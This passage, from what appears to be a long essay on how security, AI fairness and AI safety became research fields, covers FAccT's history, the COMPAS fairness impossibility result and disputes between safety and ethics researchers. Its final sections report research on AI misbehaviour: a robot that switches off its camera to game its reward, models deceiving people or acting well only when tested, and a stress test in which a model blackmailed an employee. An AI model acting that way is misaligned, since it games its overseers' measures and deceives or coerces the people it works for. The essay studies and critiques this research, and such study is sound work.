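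Peter Neumann, an eminent computer scientist who had helped design a secure operating system in 1965, spoke to the senators before L0pht did and gave much the same diagnosis, so the group did not have to persuade them alone. L0pht's members also had ordinary day jobs, and Mudge was about to teach courses at the NSA. The hearing therefore confirmed that some of them were already respectable, and showed this to a much larger audience.

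Companies soon hired many more hackers. L0pht merged with a new security firm in 2000. In 2002 Bill Gates made security Microsoft's highest priority. The company recruited Window Snyder, who came from the Boston hacker scene, and she started a conference where hackers could meet Microsoft's engineers. Hackers and companies also worked out a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the company first and publishes only after the company has fixed it or failed to take it seriously. Many researchers set a deadline, and Google's team for finding flaws has normally allowed 90 days.

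Some security professionals were unhappy that former criminal hackers were joining their field. Ranum (2000) had once believed that these hackers changed sides out of regret, but he came to think they had discovered they could "make a ton of money" doing much the same things. Some hackers also objected to the move. *Hacking Security*, by Goerzen and Coleman, describes an "anti-security" movement whose members argued that only the underground should know about flaws. Some of them encouraged attacks on hackers who had turned professional.

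The internet boom and the fear of terrorism after September 2001 would have created security jobs anyway. Goerzen and Coleman claim only that it is unclear whether, without the earlier campaign, employers would have trusted hackers to fill them. That seems reasonable, since employers could have hired only people with military or university backgrounds.

### Claims that nothing could refute

As security became more important, governments began to ask for better science. The NSA sponsored work on a "science of security" from 2008, according to *Science of Security* (Van Oorschot, 2018). Herley and van Oorschot reviewed the results and found no agreement on what the phrase meant, and no clear sign that research under this name was more scientific than other security research. Their main complaint was that security experts often make claims that no observation could refute.

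Suppose an expert says that a password must have at least eight characters, including digits and special characters, to be secure. To refute this, someone would need to find a secure password that breaks the rule. But nobody can know that a password is secure, because an attacker may guess it tomorrow. If "secure" just means that a password follows the rule, the claim is true by definition. In contrast, a claim that some measure is enough to keep a system safe is refuted as soon as someone breaks in. People can therefore learn from experience that they need more security measures, but not that they can drop any, which may be why users complain of too many.

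In the late 1970s, two researchers recommended adding digits and special characters to passwords, assuming that people would then choose nearly random ones. Organisations adopted the rule widely, but for three decades hardly anyone seems to have checked the assumption. When researchers did, they found that the rule did not have the predicted effect.

Herley and van Oorschot also object to the term "provable security". A proof concerns a mathematical model, and only observation can show whether a real system matches the model. Researchers once proved that a version of SSH, a widely used tool for connecting to distant computers, was secure. Others were later able to break it because the model left out some of the ways real software behaves.

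Other specialists had already defended different views. Hugo Krawczyk argued that no measurement can show that attacks on a code are infeasible, so cryptographers need formal models. He is right about measurement, but a proof cannot show that attacks on a real system are infeasible either. A proof does narrow the doubt to a short list of assumptions, as Herley and van Oorschot accept. Dan Geer thought security might differ from other sciences because attackers are intelligent and adapt. Herley and van Oorschot reply that the pathogens biologists study also adapt.

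Later in 2017, Jonathan Spring, Tyler Moore and David Pym objected more generally that many complaints about security's scientific status rely on ideas that philosophers have since modified or rejected. Herley and van Oorschot do rely heavily on Popper, whose test works badly as a definition of science, as Laudan showed. But their criticism does not need that definition, because it is still fair to ask anyone who recommends a security measure what evidence would make them withdraw the recommendation. Researchers can test whether firms using a measure suffer fewer break-ins than similar firms without it, although firms often hide their break-ins.

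Changing researchers' habits has been harder. For three years the organisers of one workshop tried to make authors state their hypotheses. They had almost no success, because enforcing the rule would have left them without any papers. In *Make Security Scientific Again*, Swierzy and Pohl (2025) say that security researchers still rarely ask whether their work is scientific.

### A profession and a branch of computer science

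Universities adopted the military's ideas most easily. In 1997 the Naval Postgraduate School's computer science department had a security track centred on Anderson's reference monitor (Irvine, 1997, *Naval Postgraduate School Center for INFOSEC Studies and Research*). *Ware to Start?* (2001) recommends that students begin with the Ware report because the problems it identified had not changed. In 1999 the NSA, which had once tried to take over the funding of Rivest and Adleman, designated seven universities as centres of excellence in security education. More than 400 colleges and universities now have this designation.

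Security researchers still mostly work in computer science departments. The main computing societies did not make security a separate area in their model computer science curriculum until 2013, and they published guidelines for separate cybersecurity degrees in 2017. Security research has therefore been absorbed into computer science, though it has strong conferences of its own, and security teaching is starting to look like that of a discipline. Outside universities, security is a large profession that people can still enter without studying computer science.

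Hackers are more welcome in that profession than in the research literature, where academics disagree about papers that report a new way to break a system. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, wrote that somebody has to find such flaws, but that "we should be careful not to portray the activity as research". David Basin and Srdjan Capkun reply that some of these papers give researchers broad new insights. The best ones overturn a belief about a whole class of systems, but many only add one more flaw to a long list. Schneider's distinction is fair to papers that only add a flaw, but it would also exclude much of what made hackers useful.

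The scope of computer security is also disputed. In 2019 Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told a leading academic security conference that most people harmed by technology are victims of abuse, such as harassment by a former partner, in which the abuser uses a product as it was designed to work. He wanted security specialists to work on this with social scientists and the communities most affected. Goerzen and Coleman add that a company's business model may be the main weakness, and that companies seldom pay their researchers to point this out.

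## How AI fairness research entered computer science and built its own conference

AI fairness researchers study a problem similar to the one Alex Stamos described, in which harassers use products that work as designed. A program can do exactly what its makers asked and still treat some groups worse than others. Fairness is the largest part of AI ethics, the study of how AI harms people and groups. Fairness researchers first found a place at a computer science conference, and later started their own, where lawyers and social scientists also review the papers.

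### From a workshop to two conferences

In early 2014 President Obama ordered a review of "big data". The resulting report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and it called for more technical expertise to prevent this. That December Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in Montreal. It was part of the conference now called NeurIPS, a leading meeting on machine learning (programs that learn patterns from data). Their NeurIPS announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, asked "What are meaningful formal fairness properties?" and how a program could avoid discrimination while remaining accurate. These questions presented a legal and political problem as a technical one too, which gave the conference's usual participants a reason to come.

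The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who had left her job in 2011 to study such questions, was excited that the workshop happened at all. A few other people were thinking about them when she left, though she wrote in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), on the blog mathbabe, that she knew of nobody else. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) traces the mathematical definitions to work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2011, and designers of educational tests already had their own standards of fairness.

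The workshop became a series, and FAT/ML (2018) advertised the fifth for that July in Stockholm. A separate conference, FAT\*, first met at New York University's law school in February 2018, with Barocas as general chair. About 450 people came to hear 17 peer-reviewed papers, according to ACM FAccT. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019 and renamed itself FAccT after its 2020 meeting. Three weeks before the first FAT\*, the ACM and the main scientific society for AI had held the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. It also sold out, with over 300 people, according to *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

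The organisers of both conferences thought computer scientists could not do this work alone. AIES's announcement, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, listed eight other disciplines the conference needed, from philosophy to history. In a strategic plan, ACM FAccT (2019) promised a "home" for both computer scientists and people from the other disciplines "necessary to advance our research area". For example, a computer scientist can measure how often a hiring program rejects women, but it takes a lawyer to say whether that is illegal, and a social scientist to find out what managers do with the program's advice.

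FAccT's organisers also gave these people some authority. Sebastian Benthall, who attended in 2018, noted in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* (2018) that many of the committee chairs were law professors. The next year's call for papers, ACM FAT\*'s *CFP*, offered a track for law, policy and critical work. In 2020 the organisers added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, along with sessions for criticising the field, according to *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020). These tracks gave a legal scholar's paper a better chance of reaching reviewers who understood it.

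The 2019 plan also ruled out work without "deep engagement with the social component of problems" and work on purely hypothetical problems. The second restriction excluded much of the research safety researchers were doing on future AI. AIES was more open to safety researchers, and its *Program Guide* (2018) lists two organisations concerned with existential risk among the sponsors.

### The COMPAS dispute

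The field's best-known result came out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. American courts use such scores in decisions about bail, parole and, in some states, sentencing. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants labelled high risk did reoffend.

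Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right about the numbers, and that no realistic program could have satisfied both of them. Alexandra Chouldechova, of Carnegie Mellon University, used four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of defendants who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
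- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program labels high risk.

These are always related by the formula

FPR = [p/(1−p)] · [(1−PPV)/PPV] · (1−FNR)

The formula follows from counting. Out of N defendants, pN reoffend, and the program correctly labels pN(1−FNR) of them high risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the program wrongly labels pN(1−FNR) × (1−PPV)/PPV people high risk. Dividing that number by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

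Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, but 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 350 | 210 |
| Labelled high risk and do not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = about 13% |

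The label is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get the label if they are in group A. To cut group A's false positive rate to 13 percent without missing more reoffenders, the program would need a PPV of about 84 percent for that group. The label would then be more reliable in group A, so the program would fail Northpointe's test. If the base rates differ, all three measures can match across the groups only if every high-risk label is correct.

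In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. If positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which raised the false positive rate for Black defendants further. The gap in false positive rates matters most when a high-risk label leads to a heavier penalty. If the label added a year to a sentence, people in group A who would never reoffend would serve about two months more, on average, than those in group B.

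Computer scientists knew how to work with a result like this. Like the lower bound on sorting, it applies to programs that nobody has written yet, and a referee can check it without taking a position on race or prisons. Once researchers had definitions of fairness, they could calculate how much each one reduced accuracy and write algorithms to satisfy it. A paper of this kind won one of the two best-paper awards at the 2018 conference. Benthall called the trend the "mathematization of ethics". He counted 21 definitions of fairness by then and concluded that choosing between them was a political question with no compelling scientific answer.

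### What the formulas leave out

The main objection came from within the field. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that computer scientists habitually cut a problem off from its surroundings in order to solve it, and that this can make their work on fairness ineffective or even dangerous. They described five "traps":

- Framing: researchers model only part of the system. A score can pass every test while the judges who read it make unfair decisions.
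- Portability: they reuse a tool in a setting it does not suit.
- Formalism: they expect a formula to capture everything people mean by fairness, which can depend on procedure and is open to dispute.
- Ripple effect: they ignore how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it.
- Solutionism: they overlook the possibility that the best solution involves no technology.

Two of the five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, were computer scientists who had helped run the 2018 conference, so this was not simply an attempt by outsiders to claim the subject.

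COMPAS illustrates the objection. Chouldechova's formula takes the base rates as given, but recorded reoffending depends partly on whom the police arrest. A court also can't use the formula to decide whether to hold people in jail because of a prediction. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) adds that the definitions conflict only because the decisions concern people "in an unequal society". Reformers who only balance one measure against another therefore treat that inequality as fixed. This is a good argument for wider reform, but judges still have to choose which errors to risk in the cases they hear now.

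The response to a paper from the 2018 conference shows how hard it can be to tell whether a technical improvement is good. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face recognition worked worst on darker-skinned women, and some of the companies responded by making their systems more accurate. Benthall reported that some people at the conference saw this as a victory, while others found it hard to celebrate better automated surveillance.

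*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019), by Levy, Raghavan, Barocas and three others, accepted much of this criticism but defended four uses of computing. It argued that computer scientists can measure a social problem, force people to state exactly what they want, show what technology cannot do, and draw public attention to an old injustice. The COMPAS work arguably did all four. Chouldechova had written that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The criticism therefore applies better to papers that offer a "fair" algorithm than to the impossibility result, which gives people a reason to look beyond mathematics.

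*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* uses this result to teach mathematics students that a problem caused by mathematics may have no purely mathematical solution. It also warns against leaving the problem to ethicists, who may not understand the definitions. Both points support having a mixed conference.

### Who takes part

FAccT has been less interdisciplinary than its organisers hoped. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified 61 percent of the papers from the conference's first four years as science and engineering, 30 percent as humanities, social sciences and arts, and 10 percent as law, with some papers in more than one category. Fairness was a topic in 69 percent of papers and accountability in 26 percent. Most of the work on accountability concerned technical audits or industry standards, with little on regulation. However, the share of legal, ethical and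 social research grew over the period.

The classification also shows how the definitions helped newcomers. Seventy-five papers used a ready-made dataset, most often census records of income, COMPAS scores or German credit records, while only 23 used original data. A computer scientist could download one of these files and test a new method without meeting a defendant or a loan applicant. This made the field easy to enter but also encouraged some of the habits that Selbst and colleagues criticised.

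Laufer and colleagues also surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers. Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, so the answers are weak evidence about the whole community. On a scale of one to five, respondents rated the conference 3.95 for exposing them to other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how this mixture affected peer review. One had heard people speak of engineers "with true disdain". Another complained that members now criticised things instead of doing them. Some worried that the conference drew people who cared about values away from the main technical community, or that associating with it was risky for junior researchers. Two-thirds of those who described their politics said they were liberal, and nobody chose conservative.

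Other studies examined whose experiences the research covers. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) reviewed 526 FAccT and AIES papers and judged that most had commendable goals but dealt only superficially with harm to marginalised groups. Fairness researchers criticise others for using unrepresentative data, but *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) found that 84 percent of 128 FAccT papers relied entirely on participants from Western countries. An earlier study found that the figure was 73 percent for the leading conference on how people use computers.

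### Impact statements, Google and ethics washing

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require that submitted papers include a statement of broader impact, covering the work's possible effects on society. Thousands of machine learning researchers who had never attended FAccT now had to consider those effects. But an author could add a paragraph about possible harm without changing anything else in the paper, and in 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist. The requirement was a sign that the host discipline accepted fairness researchers' questions, but it gave those researchers no authority over anyone's work. The field's own conferences were no stricter. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) found that AIES's call for papers seemed to contain nothing about impact statements, while FAccT's mainly referred authors to the ACM's code of ethics.

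Companies went further by hiring the researchers. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. FAccT published the paper in 2021. The objections do not show that the paper was right, but they do show that Google wanted the final say over what its fairness researchers published and did not give them a professor's freedom. The National Security Agency could have gained similar control over cryptographers by funding them.

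Critics use the term "ethics washing" for a company's use of ethics research to look responsible and discourage regulation. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) made the charge in detail. Technology firms sponsored FAccT and employed many of its organisers, and Google and Facebook had helped to fund the first meeting. The paper's main example was a 2021 FAccT paper reporting an audit of hiring software made by a company called Pymetrics. Pymetrics paid the university team and set the criteria for the audit, and four of the audit paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive.

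Young and colleagues compared this with research funded by tobacco and drug companies. In medicine, many studies have shown that company-funded trials tend to favour the sponsor. Young and colleagues had no such evidence for AI, and one audit cannot show that FAccT's papers are biased in general. The audit also gave outsiders access to code that companies normally keep secret. Still, readers could not know what the team would have found if it had chosen the criteria itself. Some members had complained in 2021 that authors did not have to disclose their funding. FAccT's website now has a sponsorship policy, and its pages for the 2022 and 2023 conferences include one on disclosing funding sources.

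Companies therefore took up fairness research selectively. They fixed measurable faults, such as errors in face recognition, and sponsored meetings where people discussed other faults. They were much less willing to let researchers question a valuable product.

### Absorbed and separate at once

By the usual signs, FAccT is now secure. It received 725 submissions in 2024 and 812 in 2025, according to ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025). In 2026 it received 985 and accepted 325, a third. But the organisers still found it hard to review consistently across disciplines. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports that 115 of the accepted papers were mainly about evaluating AI systems, while 30 were mainly about law and policy. The conference's procedures also come from computer science, and in 2025 the organisers had to write guides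 to a style of reviewing that many people from other disciplines didn't know. They let authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, which helps researchers whose disciplines expect journal publication.

Most AI ethics papers appear outside the field's own conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and found that about two-thirds of the ethics papers from 2020 to 2025 were at mainstream conferences on machine learning and language processing. The share at FAccT, AIES and a smaller ethics conference fell from 40 percent in the first three years to 32 percent in the last three. This is strong evidence of absorption, because mainstream reviewers now routinely accept such work. Computer science departments have also hired AI ethics faculty. Young and colleagues cite a study of these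 faculty in top American departments, which found that a large majority of the faculty had received money from big technology companies.

The mainstream conferences did not take up all parts of the subject equally. Silva and Oduro identified 254 papers that focused on race. The three ethics conferences published 55 percent of these, though they published only 2.5 percent of all the papers in the study. The four machine learning conferences published 30. Silva and Oduro wrote as critics of how AI research treats race, and their method misses papers that mention it only in the main text, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Technical researchers may also value different kinds of evidence. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that the technical ones tended to place less value on studies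 of people and to work less often with other disciplines.

Computer scientists have therefore absorbed the part of AI fairness that they can state as definitions and test on data, and a researcher can build an ordinary career in machine learning on it. Research on power, law and the experience of particular communities depends much more on FAccT and AIES. The two parts still share a conference, where a legal scholar can review a computer scientist's paper. *'Taking Stock at FAccT'* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) describes how some members invited the whole community to propose and vote on statements about FAccT's future, which they summarised in a report for its leaders.

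## How AI safety and its critics draw the field's boundaries

In 2019 FAccT's organisers ruled out papers on purely hypothetical problems, which excluded much of the research on future AI systems. Researchers who study those systems have also drawn their own boundaries, partly through the names they chose for their research.

### Friendly AI, alignment and safety

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who feared that a machine much more intelligent than people could escape human control and destroy humanity. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky called his goal "friendly AI", meaning a superintelligent machine that would act in people's interests. No program that existed at the time fit this description, so computer scientists who studied software failures had little reason to connect friendly AI with their work.

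The term "AI safety" came into use around 2015. One long-standing member of the community describes the new name as a bid for legitimacy, because it also covered ordinary problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Bo and colleagues say that AI safety and AI ethics both took formal shape in the mid-2010s, as organisations began to adopt AI systems. "AI alignment" came to mean the narrower problem of making a highly capable system pursue goals compatible with human values. By 2021 many people who worried about human extinction preferred this term because it was more specific.

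The meanings of "AI safety" and "alignment" have both changed. Some researchers now say they work on alignment to distance themselves from talk of extinction, while others adopted "AI existential safety" because "AI safety" had come to cover too much. Drexler's supporters had similar trouble with "nanotechnology", but outsiders broadened that term, whereas AI safety researchers broadened their own on purpose.

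In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues restated the older worries for machine learning researchers in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents caused by "poor design of real-world AI systems", and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
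- Scalable oversight: it cannot ask a person about every object it might throw away.
- Safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean an office and behaves dangerously in a factory.

Roytburg and Miller match three of these problems to earlier fears. Side effects, for example, correspond to Bostrom's story of a machine told to make paperclips that uses up the world to do it. But a researcher could study all five in small simulations and publish the results at an ordinary conference without having any opinion about superintelligence. It is hard to say how much this restatement helped the field grow, because AI was improving quickly at the time.

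### A broad or a narrow field?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, collected examples of people in the field who define AI safety as preventing harm from AI but in practice mean catastrophic harm from future systems. In a 2021 research agenda, researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI promised to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Research on bias, privacy and misinformation fits the stated definition, but people in the field often treat it as marginal. The definition affects which projects get money and which experts governments consult.

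The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini want members of the field to follow the broad definition in practice. They argue first that it better explains what safety researchers already have in common. Most technical safety research uses existing models and applies to many kinds of harm. A chatbot can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, because its training text contained both. A definition limited to future catastrophes would leave out much of the work members already regard as central.

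Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the broad definition would prevent more harm. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a current model, and only one adds a paragraph about future catastrophes. Under the narrow definition, only that team has done safety research, although both have the same evidence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping. They fear that companies could talk about distant dangers while resisting effective regulation. They want researchers who study the two kinds of harm to share conferences, and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

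One objection to a broad field is that it might neglect catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that its researchers would still put those risks first if work on them prevented the most harm, though they suspect other work would prevent more. This assumes that reviewers in a broad field would rank projects correctly, but they might favour harms they can measure now, just as reviewers in a narrow field might favour dramatic ones.

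The best argument for defining the field narrowly is that it needs a different kind of evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, keeps "AI safety" broad but treats alignment as a distinct problem within it. Most AI researchers try to show what a system can do and report its average performance, whereas alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do certain things, even when someone tries to make it. A system that works 99.9 percent of the time still fails 1,000 times in a million uses. That may be acceptable for photo captions, but not if a single failure could kill thousands of people. A system might also behave well in a test only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

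Specialists can also protect research on a problem that others would neglect, as conservation biologists did when they studied species that nobody hunts. Some AI ethics researchers might not want to join a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that much research on power and legitimacy is not about reducing harm, and that research on accountability aims mainly at justice for people AI has already harmed.

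Navaie's argument justifies stricter standards for claims about catastrophe better than it justifies a separate community. Engineers can demand more evidence of safety for a reactor than for a toaster while belonging to the same profession. The argument about neglect is stronger, but it depends on how much work on catastrophic risk would continue in a mixed field, which nobody has tested.

### Four ways to spread an idea

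Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the narrower community sustains itself in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). Its founding ideas include existential risk, effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (giving great weight to the welfare of future generations). Ahmed and colleagues identified four means by which members develop these ideas and pass them on:

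- web forums and career advice, which bring in newcomers and direct them towards jobs in the field;
- forecasts of how AI will develop and what it might do;
- research papers on making AI safer;
- competitions that offer prizes for work on questions the sponsors choose.

Each of these helps the others. A student might find the forums through a university club, take a job at an AI company and then use papers from the forums at work. Members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the community's assumptions with them. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation sped this up by paying for many of the community's projects. The community survived his company's bankruptcy that year.

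Frickel and Gross would expect any successful movement to have money and places to meet recruits, so the community's use of these four means is not evidence that its claims are wrong. The greater danger is that members may judge one another's work without much outside criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own system escaped some of academia's burdens but may also have lost some of its strengths. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only one community. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that AI ethics has had little comparable study, so it is hard to tell how unusual AI safety is.

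### Speculation, ideology and distraction

Some critics say that AI safety researchers are speculating. A 2022 paper cited by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack. This objection was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, cite an estimate that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles every seven months. They also give two reasons why a capable system might deceive people: systems trained with rewards often find unintended ways to earn them, and systems learn from text full of human schemes. These reasons make the danger plausible but do not show how likely it is.

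Other critics object to the ideas behind the field. In an essay for *Wired*, Timnit Gebru accused effective altruists of promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. One answer is Merton's norm of universalism, which holds that scientists should judge a claim by the evidence rather than by who makes it. Another is that people don't need to be longtermists to worry about a disaster that could kill people alive today. But shared beliefs can affect which questions people study and which results they find convincing, so critics have good reason to examine them.

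Critics who call AI safety a distraction say, in Roytburg and Miller's summary, that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups. At a summit on AI safety in Britain in 2023, Vice-President Kamala Harris asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs: "is that not existential for her?"

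Whether this charge is right depends on what people would otherwise have done. If a donor to AI safety would otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets, AI ethics has lost no funding. But a legislature that spends its only session on AI debating extinction has less time to discuss discrimination by AI systems. Some measures, such as independent audits of AI companies, can also help with both problems. Supporting the charge therefore requires evidence about particular budgets and laws.

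AI safety researchers do boundary work too. Some dismiss AI ethics as "non-technical", or accuse its researchers of denying AI's capabilities. A more reasonable complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that engineers often cannot tell how to apply a demand for "justice" when they train a model. It is fair to ask for more detail, but the lack of it does not make the demand wrong, and some of the remedies ethics researchers propose are laws rather than changes to a model.

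Politicians have used "safety" in both senses. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares a 2022 White House document, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, with a California bill about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A system could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a concept that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on its exact meaning. This vagueness also lets them postpone deciding whose safety they mean.

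### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They built a network of co-authors from the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one group.

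Roytburg and Miller's other figures allow an estimate of how many links would fall within groups under random mixing. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5 percent are with another safety author. Of those that involve an ethics author, 68.2 percent are with another ethics author. If there are only two groups, about 47 percent of all links join two safety authors, 36 percent join two ethics authors and 17 percent cross between the groups. Safety authors then have about 55 percent of the link ends, so random mixing would put about 51 percent of links within groups. The observed share is 83.1 percent, which gives a Newman's coefficient of about 0.66, roughly two-thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation. Their own tests also found more separation than chance would produce.

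However, this calculation has no category for authors who had worked on both subjects, and they made up 51 percent of the network. The study apparently either excluded them from the 83.1 percent figure or assigned each of them to one side. If it excluded them, the figure omits the people most likely to connect the two groups.

The study's best-known claim is weaker. According to its abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics, but the figures in the results table are for authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few people with many co-authors will dominate the connections in almost any such network, so this is little evidence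 of a special problem between safety and ethics.

The distances between authors are also less clear-cut than the headline figure. A chain of at most five links connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. It connected only 15.0 percent of pairs of two ethics authors, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

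Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and journals. Their safety keywords included "explainability", "testing" and "validation", so many of the authors they classed as safety researchers may never have thought about extinction. The study is therefore good evidence of separate working groups in AI research, but only indirect evidence about the community that Ahmed and colleagues described.

### Four modes of engagement

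Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what researchers write about the other side. They compared 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They then sorted the papers into four modes:

| Mode | What the authors do | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
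|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignore the other field or mention it in passing | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Put both sets of concerns side by side without discussing the disagreement | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Discuss the disagreement and look for shared work | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field's approach | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

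Open hostility is very rare in research papers, though ethics authors were more than four times as likely as safety authors to write a confrontational one. Much of the quarrel may take place on social media and web forums, which the study did not cover.

The first mode, disengagement, covers 95.4 percent of papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring cannot distinguish refusal from irrelevance. Someone who tests whether an image classifier works in fog may have no reason to discuss AI ethics. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, because agreement on the labels was only fair to moderate at first and improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements.

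About 30 percent of the few bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, often by using a safety technique to ask whose values a system should follow. None dealt with robustness against attack, which about 20 percent of the disengaged papers covered. Researchers in the two fields engage with each other more on values than on engineering, although both also study how to explain a model's decisions and whether its test scores are meaningful.

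### Scheming chatbots and signing apes

Some of the sharpest criticism of AI safety research has come from people who take its concerns seriously. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute reviewed research on whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue goals their makers did not intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

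The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers raised her like a child and recorded her most impressive moments, but did not calculate how often such sign combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later kept systematic records of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers were unintentionally prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was a jumble of 16 signs asking for an orange. Funders withdrew from the field after Terrace published his results.

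Summerfield and colleagues saw four similar weaknesses in the research on scheming up to mid-2025:

- Anecdotes: a famous report described GPT-4 hiring a worker online and lying to him, but a researcher had suggested the website and operated it for the model.
- Missing controls: one study told models to give wrong answers and found that they did, which might show only that models follow instructions.
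- Weak theory: researchers often gave a model two conflicting goals and treated its choice as scheming. A model that wavered between recommending two desserts would be doing much the same thing, and nobody would be alarmed.
- Exaggerated language: one paper used forms of the word "pretend" 137 times, although it is unclear what pretending means for a system with no fixed identity.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the article and agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need proper controls. He argued that other kinds of study, such as stress tests, need them less. In a stress test, researchers try to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules, so one clear failure is enough. He added that his team had prominently described its best-known experiment, in which a model blackmailed an employee, as a stress test. He also defended words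 such as "believes" and "wants", arguing that even if a chatbot is only playing a character, that character's apparent goals matter because users mostly deal with it.

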